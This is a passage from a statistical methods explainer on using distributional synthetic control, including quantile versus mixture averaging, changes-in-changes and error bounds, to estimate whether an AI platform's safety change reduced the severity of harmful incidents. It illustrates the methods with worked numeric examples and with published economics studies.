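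The constraint on the weights also ensures that the synthetic platform has a valid quantile function. A quantile function can never fall as q rises, and a weighted average of quantile functions never falls either if no weight is negative. For example, if one donor scores 1 and 2 at two successive ranks and another scores 0 and 3, weights of 2 and −1 would give the synthetic platform scores of 2 and then 1. This is impossible because the case ranked as worse would be milder.

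### Pooling the donors' cases

Mixture averaging applies the weights to the distribution functions:

$$\hat F_{1t}(y)=\sum_{j=2}^{J+1}w_j^*F_{jt}(y).$$

If 10% of donor A's cases and 30% of donor B's are worse than severity 3, equal weights give a synthetic platform on which 20% are. To choose the weights, the analyst minimises

$$\int\Big|\sum_{j=2}^{J+1}w_jF_{jt}(y)-F_{1t}(y)\Big|\,dy$$

for each month before the change and averages them as before. This integral is the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points by which paired cases differ, without any squaring.

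For any given weights, quantile averaging and mixture averaging produce the same mean, which is the weighted average of the donors' means. They differ only in how harm is distributed around that mean, so the choice between them matters to an analyst who cares about the worst incidents and not just average harm.

Suppose donor A has only severity-1 incidents, donor B has only severity-5 incidents, and the treated platform has half of each. Mixture averaging with equal weights reproduces the treated platform exactly. Quantile averaging cannot, because donor A's quantile is 1 and donor B's is 5 at every rank, so any weighted average of them is also the same at every rank. The best-fitting constant is 3, which gives a synthetic platform with only severity-3 incidents, though none of the real platforms has any. Even if the safety change did nothing, the analyst would estimate that it made the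 milder half of incidents 2 points milder and the worse half 2 points worse. The same gaps would appear in the months before the change, so checking the fit in those months would reveal the mistake.

Quantile averaging leads to a subtler version of this error whenever serious incidents are rare and their frequency differs between platforms. The table below includes every conversation, gives harmless ones a severity of 0, and uses equal weights, which are best for both methods.

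| Conversations per million | Donor A | Donor B | Treated | Quantile averaging | Mixture averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 5 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Severity 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Severity 0 | 999,990 | 999,970 | 999,980 | 999,970 | 999,980 |

Both counterfactuals contain 100 points of harm per million conversations, as the treated platform does. But a quantile average reaches 5 only at ranks where every donor with a positive weight is at 5. The quantile-averaged counterfactual therefore has only as many severity-5 incidents as the donor with the fewest, however small that donor's weight, and as many incidents in total as the donor with the most. On these figures, an evaluator using it would conclude that the treated platform had twice as many severity-5 incidents as it would have had without the safety change, even if the change had no effect.

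The result reverses in an example from Gunsilius, where the donors' scores form four bell curves centred on −4, −2, 2 and 4. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 1, and the treated platform's scores form a bell curve of the same width centred on 0. The donors' scores differ from one another by the same amounts at every rank, so quantile averaging with equal weights cancels the shifts and reproduces the treated platform's distribution exactly. The closest mixture puts half the weight on each of the two middle curves, which leaves two humps with a dip where the treated platform has its peak. About 8% of the synthetic cases score above 3, compared with 0.13% of the real ones, so under mixture averaging the treated platform would seem to have far fewer severe cases than its counterfactual even before the safety change.

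The choice of method depends on how the platform differs from its donors. If a chatbot serves both programmers and people seeking companionship, and the donors serve the same groups in other proportions, pooling the donors' distributions (mixture averaging) is the natural choice. If the platforms serve similar users but one model's responses are somewhat harsher to everyone, averaging at each rank (quantile averaging) makes more sense. Gunsilius and Van Dijcke (2025), who describe the Stata command disco, recommend mixtures for categorical outcomes and for distributions that are likely to be mixtures. Incident data usually meet both conditions, so mixture averaging looks like the better default for severity scores, and quantile averaging for continuous measures such as the harm score per user.

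### When the severity levels are only an ordering

Suppose an analyst relabels a three-level severity scale from 1, 2, 3 to 1, 10, 100 because they consider a severe incident a hundred times as bad as a mild one. At some rank before the safety change, donor A's case is at the lowest level, donor B's is at the highest, and the treated platform's is in the middle. With the old labels, equal weights on the two donors match the treated platform, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. With the new labels, equal weights give 50.5 instead of 10, and a match requires a weight of 1/11, or about 9%, on donor B.

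Renumbering the severity levels also changes the counterfactual. If donor B's case later improves to the middle level and donor A's does not change, the synthetic case lies halfway between the lowest and middle levels under the old numbering but only 9% of the way up under the new one, even though the incidents are the same. A quantile average of severity scores is therefore meaningful only if the distances between the scores are meaningful.

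Mixture averaging is less affected by this problem. If the weights are fixed, changing the number assigned to the middle level doesn't change the share of synthetic cases at or below that level. The weights can still depend on the numbering when no combination of donors fits exactly, because the 1-Wasserstein distance multiplies the gap between the distribution functions at each level by the distance to the next level. The example below uses three platforms with the following incidents.

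| Share of incidents | Donor A | Donor B | Treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the lowest level | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| At the highest level | 2% | 10% | 2% |

If the severity levels are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the best fit gives each donor half the weight. This matches the 30% but puts 6% of synthetic incidents at the highest level. If the levels are numbered 1, 10 and 100, errors at the top matter ten times as much as errors lower down, so all the weight goes to donor A, which matches the 2% but misses the 30%. An evaluator could therefore triple the counterfactual number of severe incidents by choosing the equally spaced scale. Even if the numbers are fixed in advance, the analyst should check whether the conclusion holds with another reasonable set.

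### Other ways to fit the weights

The month 3 example used the same weights for the least and most harmed users. Chen (2020), in *A distributional synthetic control method for policy evaluation*, instead fits separate weights at each quantile. The method first removes the part of each unit's history that observable common factors, such as a time trend, can explain. It then matches the remainder of the treated unit's quantile to a weighted average of the donors' remainders. This makes it possible to use a donor pool even when the treated unit has a higher level or a steeper trend than any donor.

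Chen used the method to study the weekly earnings of restaurant workers after increases in US state minimum wages. The estimated effects on mean earnings were similar in Oregon in the first quarter of 1997 ($3.48) and Washington in the first quarter of 1999 ($4.15), but the effects along the distribution ran in opposite directions.

| Effect on weekly earnings | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
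|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, early 1997 | $6.68 | $2.42 | $1.36 |
| Washington, early 1999 | $2.66 | $3.25 | $5.32 |

A safety evaluator might want the flexibility of separate weights if some donors resemble the treated platform in everyday harm and others in extreme harm. But the figures in each row then come from three different synthetic states, and nothing guarantees that higher quantiles are at least as large as lower ones. Suppose donor A's scores are 4 at the median and 6 at the 60th percentile, and donor B's are 2 and 3. If the counterfactual uses only donor A for the median and only donor B for the 60th percentile, it falls from 4 to 3 as the rank rises, which can't happen in a real distribution.

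The method also needs data from many periods before the change, because each period provides only one number at a given quantile. Chen required at least 20 quarters before each wage increase. ChatGPT has not existed that long, although monthly data would provide 20 points in under two years.

More recently, Liu (2026) argued in *Recovering Counterfactual Distributions via Wasserstein GANs* that quantile averaging itself fails when the outcome distribution has several peaks or when the treated unit's outcomes lie outside the donors' range.

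A simulation by Liu shows that the complaint about several peaks is sound. Half of the treated unit's outcomes came from a group averaging 5 and half from a group averaging 20. The four donors each had a single peak, around 2, 12, 18 and 25. Quantile averaging produced one peak between the two real ones because it averages the donors' values, just as it turned severities of 1 and 5 into 3. A mixture of the donors recovered both peaks.

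Liu chooses the donors' mixture weights with a Wasserstein GAN, which alternates between two procedures with opposing goals until the weights settle. The first trains a neural network, called the critic, to find a function of the outcome whose average differs as much as possible between the treated unit and the synthetic one. The function may not change by more than one unit per unit of outcome, and under that limit the largest difference equals the 1-Wasserstein distance. The second procedure adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. A small penalty on uneven weights makes the solution unique.

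The evidence on mismatched ranges is much weaker. Liu's formal argument applies to density functions, where the squared gap stops carrying information once the two distributions no longer overlap, but Gunsilius compares quantile functions. If every case on the treated platform scores 3, while one donor's cases all score 4 and another's all score 5, the squared quantile gaps are 1 and 4, and the method correctly prefers the nearer donor. In the simulation of this problem, Liu used a stand-in for quantile averaging that minimised squared gaps between distribution functions. The stand-in's weights became erratic as the ranges separated, while the GAN gave each of the four donors about 25%. Liu attributes those equal shares to the penalty, which the stand-in lacked.

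A test with outliers has the same difficulty. Liu replaced 1–4% of the treated unit's data with extreme values and measured how far the estimated weights were from the true ones, which were 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. The typical error was about 0.39 for the stand-in and 0.06 for the GAN. But ignoring the data and giving every donor a weight of 0.25 would have produced an error of 0.07 by the usual formula. Squaring makes quantile averaging sensitive to extreme values, so the concern is reasonable, but this test provides little evidence of how large the problem is or how well the GAN solves it. Liu's application to household incomes in Kansas after the state's 2012 tax cuts doesn't settle the question of mismatched ranges either, because incomes there were well within the range of incomes in the donor states.

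A single severity score does not require the neural network, because the 1-Wasserstein distance is then the area between two distribution functions, and mixture averaging minimises it directly. A GAN could be useful for an evaluator who wants to match several outcomes jointly, such as an incident's severity and the number of people it affected. Quantile averaging cannot be used in that case because combinations of outcomes have no natural ranking from mildest to worst. In a two-dimensional simulation, Liu's method reproduced all four clusters of a mixture.

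### A complete application: Microsoft's return to office

*Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution* uses both kinds of averaging on the same event. In April 2022, Microsoft began requiring staff to work in the office half the time. To measure the effect on tenure (how long employees had been with the company), the researchers used a commercial résumé database. In the quarter before the mandate, it contained about 49,000 Microsoft employees, or roughly 42% of the company's estimated US workforce.

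The donors were 31 technology firms. Each had no layoffs during the three quarters of the study, had no mandate of its own until at least a quarter later, and had at least 5% as many résumés as Microsoft. Including Microsoft, the sample held 1,141,518 observations, each of one person's job in one quarter. The researchers fitted weights to the two quarters before the mandate. Amazon received the largest weight (0.19), followed by Autodesk (0.13) and Dell (0.11). The synthetic Microsoft had nearly the same distribution of tenure as the real one in both quarters.

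In the quarter after the mandate, tenure at Microsoft was lower than at its synthetic counterpart, and the gap widened with tenure, reaching about two months in the top deciles. Gunsilius and Van Dijcke repeated the analysis on a perturbed version of the data and reported the effect by quartile.

| Quartile of tenure | Effect in days |
|---|---|
| Shortest | −6.7 |
| Second | −21.4 |
| Third | −50.5 |
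| Longest | −54.8 |

An employee's tenure can't fall while they stay in a job, so the tenure distribution shifted because the mix of people leaving changed. *Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution* found no detectable change in the rate at which staff left Microsoft, but those who left had an average tenure about 111 days longer than in the counterfactual.

For job titles, the researchers switched to mixture averaging. The database ranks titles from 1 (unpaid) to 10 (top executive), with senior staff at 5, owners at 6 and partners at 7. A quantile average of a senior employee and a partner would be an owner, which makes no sense. The mixture put the most weight on Protiviti (0.32), LinkedIn (0.21) and Intuit (0.18). LinkedIn is an odd donor because Microsoft owns it, but the researchers describe it as fully independent, and it did not introduce its own mandate until more than a year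 later. After Microsoft's mandate, trainees, entry-level staff and managers made up about 1.7% more of its workforce than of the synthetic one.

They also grouped tenure into whole years and applied mixture averaging. The share of employees with up to three years at the company rose by about 2%, consistent with the quantile averaging result. An evaluator of a safety change could run the same check when the outcome is continuous, since an effect that appears under only one method may come from the averaging method rather than the change.

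The researchers repeated the analysis for Apple and SpaceX, which imposed mandates at about the same time. The results for titles were similar, but they found no effect on continuous tenure, and the synthetic firms fitted poorly even before the mandates. They suspect that they had too few résumés, about 29,000 for Apple and 2,800 for SpaceX. When they sorted tenure into five-year bins, they again found an effect in the expected direction.

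Even at Microsoft, the researchers had too little data for stable estimates at the very top of the tenure distribution, so they discarded the 10% of employees with the longest tenure. An evaluation of harm per conversation can't discard the top of its distribution, since all of the incidents may lie in the top 0.1%.

Standard software settings can cause the same loss without the analyst noticing. The disco command for Stata divides the distribution into a grid of 100 points by default. If one conversation in a thousand contains an incident, nearly all of these points fall among harmless conversations, where every platform scores 0 and any weights fit perfectly. Two of disco's options restrict the range of quantiles, so an analyst could start the range at 0.998 to put the grid where the incidents are. There is also an R package, which RDocumentation's *DiSCos* describes, and a Python version,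 which can also compute summaries of the counterfactual such as Gini coefficients, according to mlsynth's *Distributional Synthetic Control (DSC)*.

With mixture averaging, the analyst compares the distribution functions only at the severity levels, so the choice of grid can't cause incidents to be missed. But common incidents still dominate the choice of weights. Suppose a platform has 900 severity-1 and 10 severity-5 incidents per million conversations. A synthetic platform with no severity-5 incidents differs from it by a total of 50 per million across the severity levels. The difference is the same for a synthetic platform that has all ten severity-5 incidents but 50 too many or too few severity-1 incidents. A close overall fit can therefore hide a complete failure to match the severity-5 incidents, so the analyst has to check that level separately.

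## When weights fitted before the change remain valid after it

Even a synthetic platform that matches the treated one at every severity level, including severity 5, matches it only in the months before the safety change. Nazaret, Shi and Blei (2023), in *On the Misspecification of Linear Assumptions in Synthetic Control*, state the two conditions that ordinary synthetic control needs. Applied to distributions, they are:

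1. Before the safety change, a weighted combination of the donors reproduces the treated platform's distribution of harm.
2. Without the safety change, the same weights would have reproduced it afterwards.

An analyst can check the first condition against data but can't check the second directly, because the treated platform no longer exists without its safety change. The analyst has to justify the second condition with an argument about how harm changes over time on different platforms, and quantile averaging needs quite a different argument from mixture averaging.

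### Distances that grow or shrink together

Theorem 1 of Gunsilius supports quantile averaging. In its model, each platform has an unobserved distribution of risk, which depends on things like what its users want and how vulnerable they are. Each month, a function h turns this into the platform's distribution of harm. The function can change from month to month, but it is the same for every platform. It must also be a scaled isometry, meaning that it multiplies every 2-Wasserstein distance between platforms by the same factor. According to mlsynth's summary of the theorem, the synthetic quantile function is then the one the treated platform would have had without the change.

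A short calculation shows why distances are enough. Let $D_{1j}$ be the distance between the treated platform and donor j, and $D_{jk}$ the distance between donors j and k. For any weights that sum to one, the squared distance between the treated platform and its quantile-averaged counterpart is

$$E^2=\sum_j w_jD_{1j}^2-\frac12\sum_j\sum_k w_jw_kD_{jk}^2.$$

If every distance doubles, E doubles for any choice of weights. The weights that minimized E before the change therefore still minimize it afterwards, and if E was zero, it stays zero.

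If E was not zero before the change, it does not become zero afterward. Suppose that at every quantile two donors have severities of 2 and 6 and the treated platform has a severity of 8. The best non-negative weights put all the weight on the second donor and leave a gap of 2. If harm then doubles everywhere, those weights are still the best available, but the gap grows to 4, and a filter that did nothing appears to have raised harm by 4 points. The theorem in Gunsilius's working paper does not list an exact fit before the change as a premise, and its proof shows only that the best weights remain the best. Recovering the true counterfactual also requires the exact fit, a premise that later extensions of the method make explicit.

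The common factor is the stricter requirement. In the table below, the donors have severities of 2 and 6 at some quantile, the treated platform has 4, and equal weights fit exactly. The safety change has no effect, so the true counterfactual equals the treated platform's observed severity.

| Severity at the quantile | Donor A | Donor B | Synthetic | Treated | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
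| Before | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| After, if harm rises by 1 everywhere | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| After, if harm rises by half everywhere | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| After, if severity x becomes x²/4 everywhere | 1 | 9 | 5 | 4 | −1 |

A common shift or rescaling causes no error. In the last row, the filter appears to cut harm by 1 point although it did nothing, because the treated platform's distances from the two donors did not grow by the same factor. The platform was 2 points from each donor before the change, but 3 points from one and 5 from the other afterwards.

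A new jailbreak could cause a movement like the one in the last row, since it may do far more harm on a badly defended platform than on a well-defended one. Whenever harm rises more steeply on platforms that were already worse, the synthetic platform overstates the counterfactual harm and makes the safety change look more effective than it was. When the worst platforms improve fastest, the synthetic platform can understate the counterfactual harm and make the change look less effective.

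The error is smaller when the donors resemble the treated platform. With donors at 3 and 5 instead of 2 and 6, the synthetic value after the change would be 4.25 and the error would be 0.25 points.

Changing the scale can also remove the error. If the analyst takes logarithms of severity, squaring becomes a doubling and dividing by 4 becomes a shift, so the movement is a shift and a rescaling. The weights that fit the logarithms before the change are about 0.37 and 0.63, and afterwards they give exactly 4. But both sets of weights fit perfectly before the change, so a single earlier month cannot show which scale is right. Several months might. On the wrong scale the best weights drift as harm moves, which is why mlsynth recommends looking for a donor whose monthly weight steadily rises or falls. (Logarithms are no use for harm per conversation, where most scores are 0.)

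### Platforms as mixtures of users

Mixture averaging has a justification that does not restrict how harm moves in this way. Shi, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *On the Assumptions of Synthetic Control Methods*, treat a state as a collection of people of different types. Someone of a given type has the same expected outcome in every state, and the states differ only in how many people of each type they contain. For AI platforms, let $P_j(s)$ be type s's share of conversations on platform j, and let $F_t(y\mid s)$ be the distribution of harm for that type in month t. The share of conversations worse than severity y is then

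$$1-F_{jt}(y)=\sum_s P_j(s)\,\bigl(1-F_t(y\mid s)\bigr).$$

If weights make the donors' average user mix match the treated platform's, they also reproduce its harm at every severity level and in every month. Shi and colleagues prove this for averages, but the result extends to distribution functions because their values are shares, and a share is the average of a yes-or-no outcome.

Suppose programmers account for 80% of conversations on donor A, 20% on donor B and 50% on the treated platform, and people seeking companionship account for the rest. Between the two months, the rate of serious incidents halves for programmers and triples for people seeking companionship.

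| Serious incidents per million conversations | Programmers | Companionship | Donor A | Donor B | Equal weights | Treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 100 | 28 | 82 | 55 | 55 |
| After | 5 | 300 | 64 | 241 | 152.5 | 152.5 |

Mixture averaging gives the right answer even though no common shift or rescaling describes how the two types changed. The same reasoning does not justify quantile averaging, because a platform's median is not the average of its types' medians. In simulations by Shi and colleagues, ordinary synthetic control predicted the counterfactual for means but not for medians.

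Their theorem requires four assumptions. People of the same type must have the same outcomes on every platform. The mix of the types that distinguish the treated platform from its donors must stay fixed over time. There must be at least as many donors as there are of these distinguishing types, and every type on the treated platform must also appear on some donor. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and some of them may be negative. If companionship made up 90% of the treated platform's conversations, the weights would have to be −1/6 on donor A and 7/6 on donor B.

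The number of types matters because a few donors can match the treated platform's history by accident. Shi and colleagues simulated five donors and raised the number of distinguishing types from 2 to 11. Once there were more types than donors, the error in the counterfactual rose sharply, much faster than the error in fitting the earlier data. Adding a very different donor can increase the error because it brings in new types to match.

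Under the model, a donor can be any group of people, so an analyst could split a comparison platform into its coding and companionship conversations and weight them separately. The analyst could also match the platforms on the share of users in each age band, but not on users' average age, since harm need not rise in a straight line with age. In another simulation by Shi and colleagues, matching on unsuitable averages like this raised the squared error of the counterfactual from 0.14 to 0.24, even though the fit to the earlier data slightly improved.

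### When the platform shapes the outcome

Shi and colleagues' main example is about cigarettes, and it is reasonable to suppose that similar people smoke similar amounts in California and Nevada. Supposing the same about AI services is much less reasonable, because the platform produces half of every conversation. OpenAI's tests of its August and October models showed that responses to the same conversations can differ greatly between models. The same person can therefore face very different risks on two platforms, which contradicts the first assumption.

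One could try to save the assumption by counting the model as part of the type, so that a lonely teenager using one company's model is a different type from a lonely teenager using another's. But then no donor has any of the treated platform's types, so the overlap assumption fails instead. The exception is a donor that licenses the same model and adds its own interface and filters. That donor could be a very good comparison if the safety change is a filter outside the model, but if the change is in the model itself, the donor may receive it too.

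But the assumption is stricter than it needs to be. A platform can have its own safeguards as long as they stop a constant share of each type's incidents. In this example, the rates in the previous table are those without safeguards, and the treated platform stops 30% of companionship incidents. Donor C has 40% companionship conversations and stops half of their incidents. Donor D has 60% and stops a sixth.

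| Serious incidents per million conversations | Donor C | Donor D | Equal weights | Treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 26 | 54 | 40 | 40 |
| After, safeguards equally effective | 63 | 152 | 107.5 | 107.5 |
| After, a jailbreak defeats donor C's safeguard | 123 | 152 | 137.5 | 107.5 |

In the last row, a filter that did nothing appears to prevent 30 serious incidents per million. The donors and the treated platform already had different safeguards, but this did not bias the estimate until one of those safeguards stopped working. For AI platforms, the assumption that safeguards stay equally effective over time seems the most doubtful, because attackers look for weaknesses in particular models and companies replace those models every few months.

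Chen and Feng (2023), in *Group-Heterogeneous Changes-in-Changes and Distributional Synthetic Controls*, address this problem for quantile averaging. In Gunsilius's model, an outcome depends only on the individual and the date, so two pupils of equal ability would get the same test score in the same year regardless of how good their teachers were. Chen and Feng add a term for the group, such as teacher quality in a school, that can change between periods. On an AI platform, this term would represent the current model and safeguards.

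With such a term, comparing platforms in the same month can give wrong results. Suppose each platform alternates between good and bad model versions, so that its severity at some quantile switches between two values.

| Severity at one quantile | Odd months | Even months |
|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 2 | 4 |
| Donor B | 6 | 4 |
| Treated | 3 | 5 |

In even months both donors are at 4, so no weights that sum to one can produce the treated platform's 5. Chen and Feng would first sort each platform's months from mildest to worst. Donor A then has 2 and 4, donor B has 4 and 6, and equal weights reproduce the treated platform's 3 and 5. Their counterfactual describes the range of months after the change, not any particular month. They explicitly assume that some weights fit exactly before the change, and they allow different weights at different quantiles.

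The method requires many months before and after the change, during which each platform's own term must keep the same distribution apart from a smooth trend that the analyst can subtract. Steady model improvement might count as such a trend, but a new model that halves harm overnight would not. Chen and Feng also assume that individuals do not choose a group for its unobserved quality, which is hard to believe when people who want prohibited output can look for the platform with the weakest filter. The approach addresses the right problem, but AI services rarely stay stable long enough for anyone to use it.

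### Following changes instead of matching levels

Changes-in-changes, which Susan Athey and Guido Imbens published in 2006, needs no weights. It takes a case on the treated platform before the safety change, finds the rank that a case of equal severity had on a comparison platform in the same month, and looks up the severity at that rank after the change. Hounyo (2026), in *Distributional Difference-in-Differences*, gives the formula. With s for the month before, t for the month after and C for the comparison platform, it is

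$$F^0_{1t}(y)=F_{1s}\Bigl(F_{Cs}^{-1}\bigl(F_{Ct}(y)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

This method works for the change that made quantile averaging fail. If severity x becomes x²/4 on every platform, a comparison platform that had cases at severity 4 still has 4 at the same rank afterwards, so the method gives the treated platform's true counterfactual of 4. It would also work for any other change that was common to all platforms and preserved the order of cases, however nonlinear.

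In exchange, a given rank on the comparison platform has to mean the same thing in both months. If that platform gains a million low-risk users, its serious cases move to higher ranks, and the method wrongly counts this as a fall in severity. The comparison platform must also have had cases as severe as the treated platform's. On a five-level scale, many cases are also tied. If the comparison platform's severity-3 cases later split between 2 and 4, the data don't show which way the treated platform's severity-3 cases would have gone. The classic version also has no term for the platform's own model. Chen and Feng add one, but their version relies on having many groups, and there are few large AI platforms.

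Gunsilius says distributional synthetic control rests on the same mathematical theory. It doesn't need individuals to keep their order, according to mlsynth, but it has to restrict how distances change. Neither condition is a weaker form of the other, and Hounyo likewise warns against treating different distributional methods as interchangeable.

Distributional difference-in-differences follows changes in shares. In the version Hounyo uses for illustration, the analyst adds the comparison platform's change at each severity level to the treated platform's earlier figure:

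$$F^0_{1t}(y)=F_{1s}(y)+F_{Ct}(y)-F_{Cs}(y).$$

In the example with programmers and companionship users, the treated platform had 55 serious incidents per million before the change. Donor A's rate rose by 36, which implies a counterfactual of 91, and donor B's rose by 159, which implies 214. The correct counterfactual was 152.5. Neither donor alone had the right mix of users, and subtracting the earlier level could not correct for that. The formula can also produce a negative rate, which is impossible. If the treated platform starts at 10 incidents per million and the comparison platform falls from 30 to 10, the counterfactual is −10. Rounding it up to zero would hide the evidence that the assumption was false.

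Hounyo mainly examines how to combine results across several groups that receive the same treatment, perhaps at different times, such as ten platforms that a regulator requires to add a filter. One can estimate the quantile effect on each platform and average the results, or pool the platforms' distributions and then compare quantiles. In a two-group example, the average effect is +1 at both the 20th and 80th percentiles, while the pooled effects are about 0 and +2. This could happen if the change did nothing on a platform with mild harm and added 2 points on a platform with severe harm.

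The order of aggregation can change the sign of the estimated effect. When Hounyo reanalysed a public dataset on minimum wages and changed only that order, the effect at the 10th percentile went from −0.050 to +0.068. An evaluator should choose the order before seeing the results, based on whether they care about the typical platform or about all the platforms' users together. Neither order can correct a bad counterfactual, because both calculations start from the same estimated distributions.

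### When the mix of users shifts

The user-type model fails when the mix of users changes. In the earlier example, suppose companionship would have grown from 50% to 60% of the treated platform's conversations with or without the filter. If the filter did nothing, the platform's rate after the change would be 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 300, or 182 serious incidents per million. The synthetic platform's rate would still be 152.5, so the filter would appear to have added 29.5 incidents per million.

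A conditional estimator compares like with like. Wied (2026), in *A Synthetic Control Approach to Conditional Distributional Treatment Effects*, models the distribution of outcomes for people with given characteristics x, such as education and work experience. For each outcome level y, the analyst runs a regression that predicts whether a case is at or below y:

$$F_{jt}(y\mid x)=\Lambda\bigl(x'\theta_{jt}(y)\bigr).$$

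Here Λ is a fixed function that turns any number into a probability, as in a logit or probit regression, and θ contains the coefficients. The central assumption is that the treated group's coefficients would have changed by a weighted average of the changes in the donors' coefficients.

For the AI platforms, x would be the type of conversation. The analyst would estimate counterfactual rates of 5 for programmers and 300 for companionship users, then weight them by the treated platform's actual mix of 40% and 60%. This gives 182, and the false effect disappears. Here too, the analyst must average the conditional distributions over the users before reading off any quantile. Each platform can also have its own coefficients, so a programmer's risk can differ between platforms.

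Conditioning can reveal effects that an overall comparison misses. In Wied's simulations, the treatment raised outcomes for some people and lowered them for others, which left the overall distribution almost unchanged. A test of the overall distribution rarely detected the effect, while the conditional test detected it more and more often as samples grew. In an application to New Jersey's 1992 minimum-wage increase, the effect was concentrated among workers with little education and experience. A safety filter might similarly help teenagers while making no visible difference to adults.

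The estimator adjusts only for characteristics that every platform records in the same way. If users disguise companionship as fiction writing to get past the filter, the filter affects the recorded type, so using the post-change mix would be a mistake. It would also be a mistake if the filter drove companionship users away, because the calculation would leave out any fall in harm that came from their departure.

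Wied's main estimator, like the others, assumes an exact fit before the change. An alternative starts from the treated group's own earlier coefficients and adds the donors' weighted changes. It doesn't need an exact fit, but it still assumes parallel changes and gives noisier estimates. Wied also proposes a test that treats earlier periods as if the change had already happened and checks whether the method finds a false effect. For AI platforms, this test is most useful if the earlier months include events that could make the weights invalid, such as a major model release or a widespread jailbreak, because passing it in quiet months is only weak evidence that the weights would remain valid through such an event.

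### How large could the error be?

When the donors cannot match the treated platform's users exactly, Nazaret and colleagues put a limit on the resulting error in an average. If $p_1$ is the treated platform's distribution of user characteristics and $\hat p_1$ the synthetic platform's, then

$$\text{error}\le \ell\,W_1(p_1,\hat p_1).$$

$W_1$ is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two populations, and ℓ is the most that the expected outcome can change per unit of distance between users. With two types of user, the bound on the error is the share of mismatched users times the largest plausible difference in expected outcome between the types. If 10% are mismatched and the types' rates of serious incidents differ by at most 400 per million, the error is at most 40 per million. The false effect of 29.5 in the last example falls within that limit. Mismatch could account for all of an estimated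 reduction of 25 per million, but not all of a reduction of 60.

Nazaret and colleagues applied the bound to California's 1988 tobacco programme, using census data on each state's population. Cigarette sales stayed within the bound's limits before the programme and fell outside them afterwards, which is evidence that the programme affected sales.

This bound requires data on every relevant characteristic. A second bound allows for unobserved characteristics by adding the worst error in the months before the change and a term that nobody can calculate. The researchers argue that this last term is small. They also assume that the unobserved characteristics are independent of the observed ones and that the effects of the two add together. The effects would not simply add if, say, loneliness were more dangerous for teenagers than for adults.

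Both bounds assume that people with the same characteristics have the same expected outcome on every platform, so they don't cover the jailbreak that defeated only donor C's safeguard. To judge whether such a jailbreak could explain the estimate, an analyst can calculate how large a rise at C would produce it. Donor C had half the weight, so a rise of 60 incidents per million that the other platforms didn't share was enough to create an apparent reduction of 30. If C's rate has jumped by that much in past months while the other platforms' rates stayed flat, a reduction of 30 is weak evidence that the filter worked.

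A similar calculation is possible for curved movements such as x²/4. If the fit before the change is exact and K is the greatest curvature (the largest absolute second derivative) of the common movement, the error at a given quantile is at most

$$\frac K2\sum_j w_j(x_j-\bar x)^2,$$

where $x_j$ is donor j's severity before the change and $\bar x$ is the weighted average. For x²/4, K is 0.5. Donors at 2 and 6 have a weighted variance of 4, so the limit is 1, which is exactly the error in the example. The analyst can't observe K for the month of the change, but can report how large it would have to be to explain the whole estimated effect and compare that with how the donors moved in earlier months.

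### When no donor has as heavy a tail

All of these calculations become less informative when the treated platform has a higher rate of severe incidents than any donor. This is likely, since a company may well introduce a filter because its platform had an unusually bad record. Suppose it had 50 severity-5 incidents per million conversations before the filter, and the donors had 10 and 30. With non-negative weights, neither mixture averaging nor quantile averaging can produce a rate above 30.

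After the filter, the treated platform is at 42, the worse donor has fallen to 24, and the other is still at 10. The estimated effect depends on how the analyst fills the gap.

| Assumption about the treated platform without the filter | Counterfactual | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| It would have matched the worse donor | 24 | +18 |
| It would have fallen by as many incidents as the worse donor | 44 | −2 |
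| It would have fallen by the same percentage as the worse donor | 40 | +2 |
| Weights of 2 and −1 on the donors would still have fitted | 38 | +4 |

Synthetic control with ordinary weights would give the result in the first row, which is clearly wrong because the gap of 20 was there before the filter. The other three assumptions are all consistent with the earlier data but lead to different conclusions about whether the filter helped.

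The last row uses negative weights, which *disco* allows through its nosimplex option. They fit the earlier figures exactly, since 2 × 30 − 10 is 50. But with these weights, if the safer donor had worsened from 10 to 20, the treated platform's counterfactual would have fallen from 38 to 28. It is hard to see why more harm on one platform should mean less on another.

*Imperfect Synthetic Controls* (2026) suggests building synthetic versions of the untreated units as well. Before the filter, the worse donor's 30 was halfway between the treated platform's 50 and the safer donor's 10. Afterwards the halfway point is 26, but the worse donor's actual figure is 24. Dividing the difference of 2 by the treated platform's weight of one half gives an effect of +4. This method uses no negative weights, but it gives the same answer as the last row because it relies on the same straight-line relationship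 between the three platforms. It is useful for finding information in the donors, but it still requires extrapolation.

An analyst should therefore check for this problem before estimating anything. mlsynth recommends plotting the treated platform's quantile function against the synthetic one in several earlier months and checking for a consistent gap in the tail. It also suggests capping outcomes at the 99th percentile and refitting to test whether extreme values are driving the weights, but this does not suit rare harms. If fewer than one conversation in a hundred contains an incident, the cap would turn every incident into a 0.

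The analyst could also restrict the comparison to severity levels at which the donors surround the treated platform, and draw no conclusion about the rest. But this leaves out severity 5, which may be the reason for the filter. A better solution is to add a donor with an even heavier tail, such as a service with very weak safeguards. That donor would have to serve similar users and respond similarly to new jailbreaks, and a platform with hardly any safeguards may do neither.

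## What a lower harm distribution does and does not show

Even with suitable donors and a correct counterfactual distribution, the observed distribution can be lower in more than one sense. A clear fall also does not show which users benefited or which kinds of harm declined.

### Two meanings of "lower"

In the strict sense, a lower harm distribution means first-order stochastic dominance, where the observed quantile is no higher than the counterfactual quantile at any q. Equivalently, the share of conversations worse than any given severity is no larger than it would have been without the safety change. Total harm then cannot be higher than it would have been without the change, whatever numbers we assign to the severity levels, as long as worse levels get higher numbers. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) compares baseball outcomes in this way, on a scale from an out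 to a home run, without having to decide how many singles a home run is worth.

A weaker ordering, which actuaries use for losses, compares the average harm in the worst share of cases, for every such share. Guéant (2026), in *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One*, calls it the increasing convex order. In the notation used earlier, with $F_{1t}^{-1}$ for the observed quantile function and $\hat F_{1t}^{-1}$ for the counterfactual one, it requires

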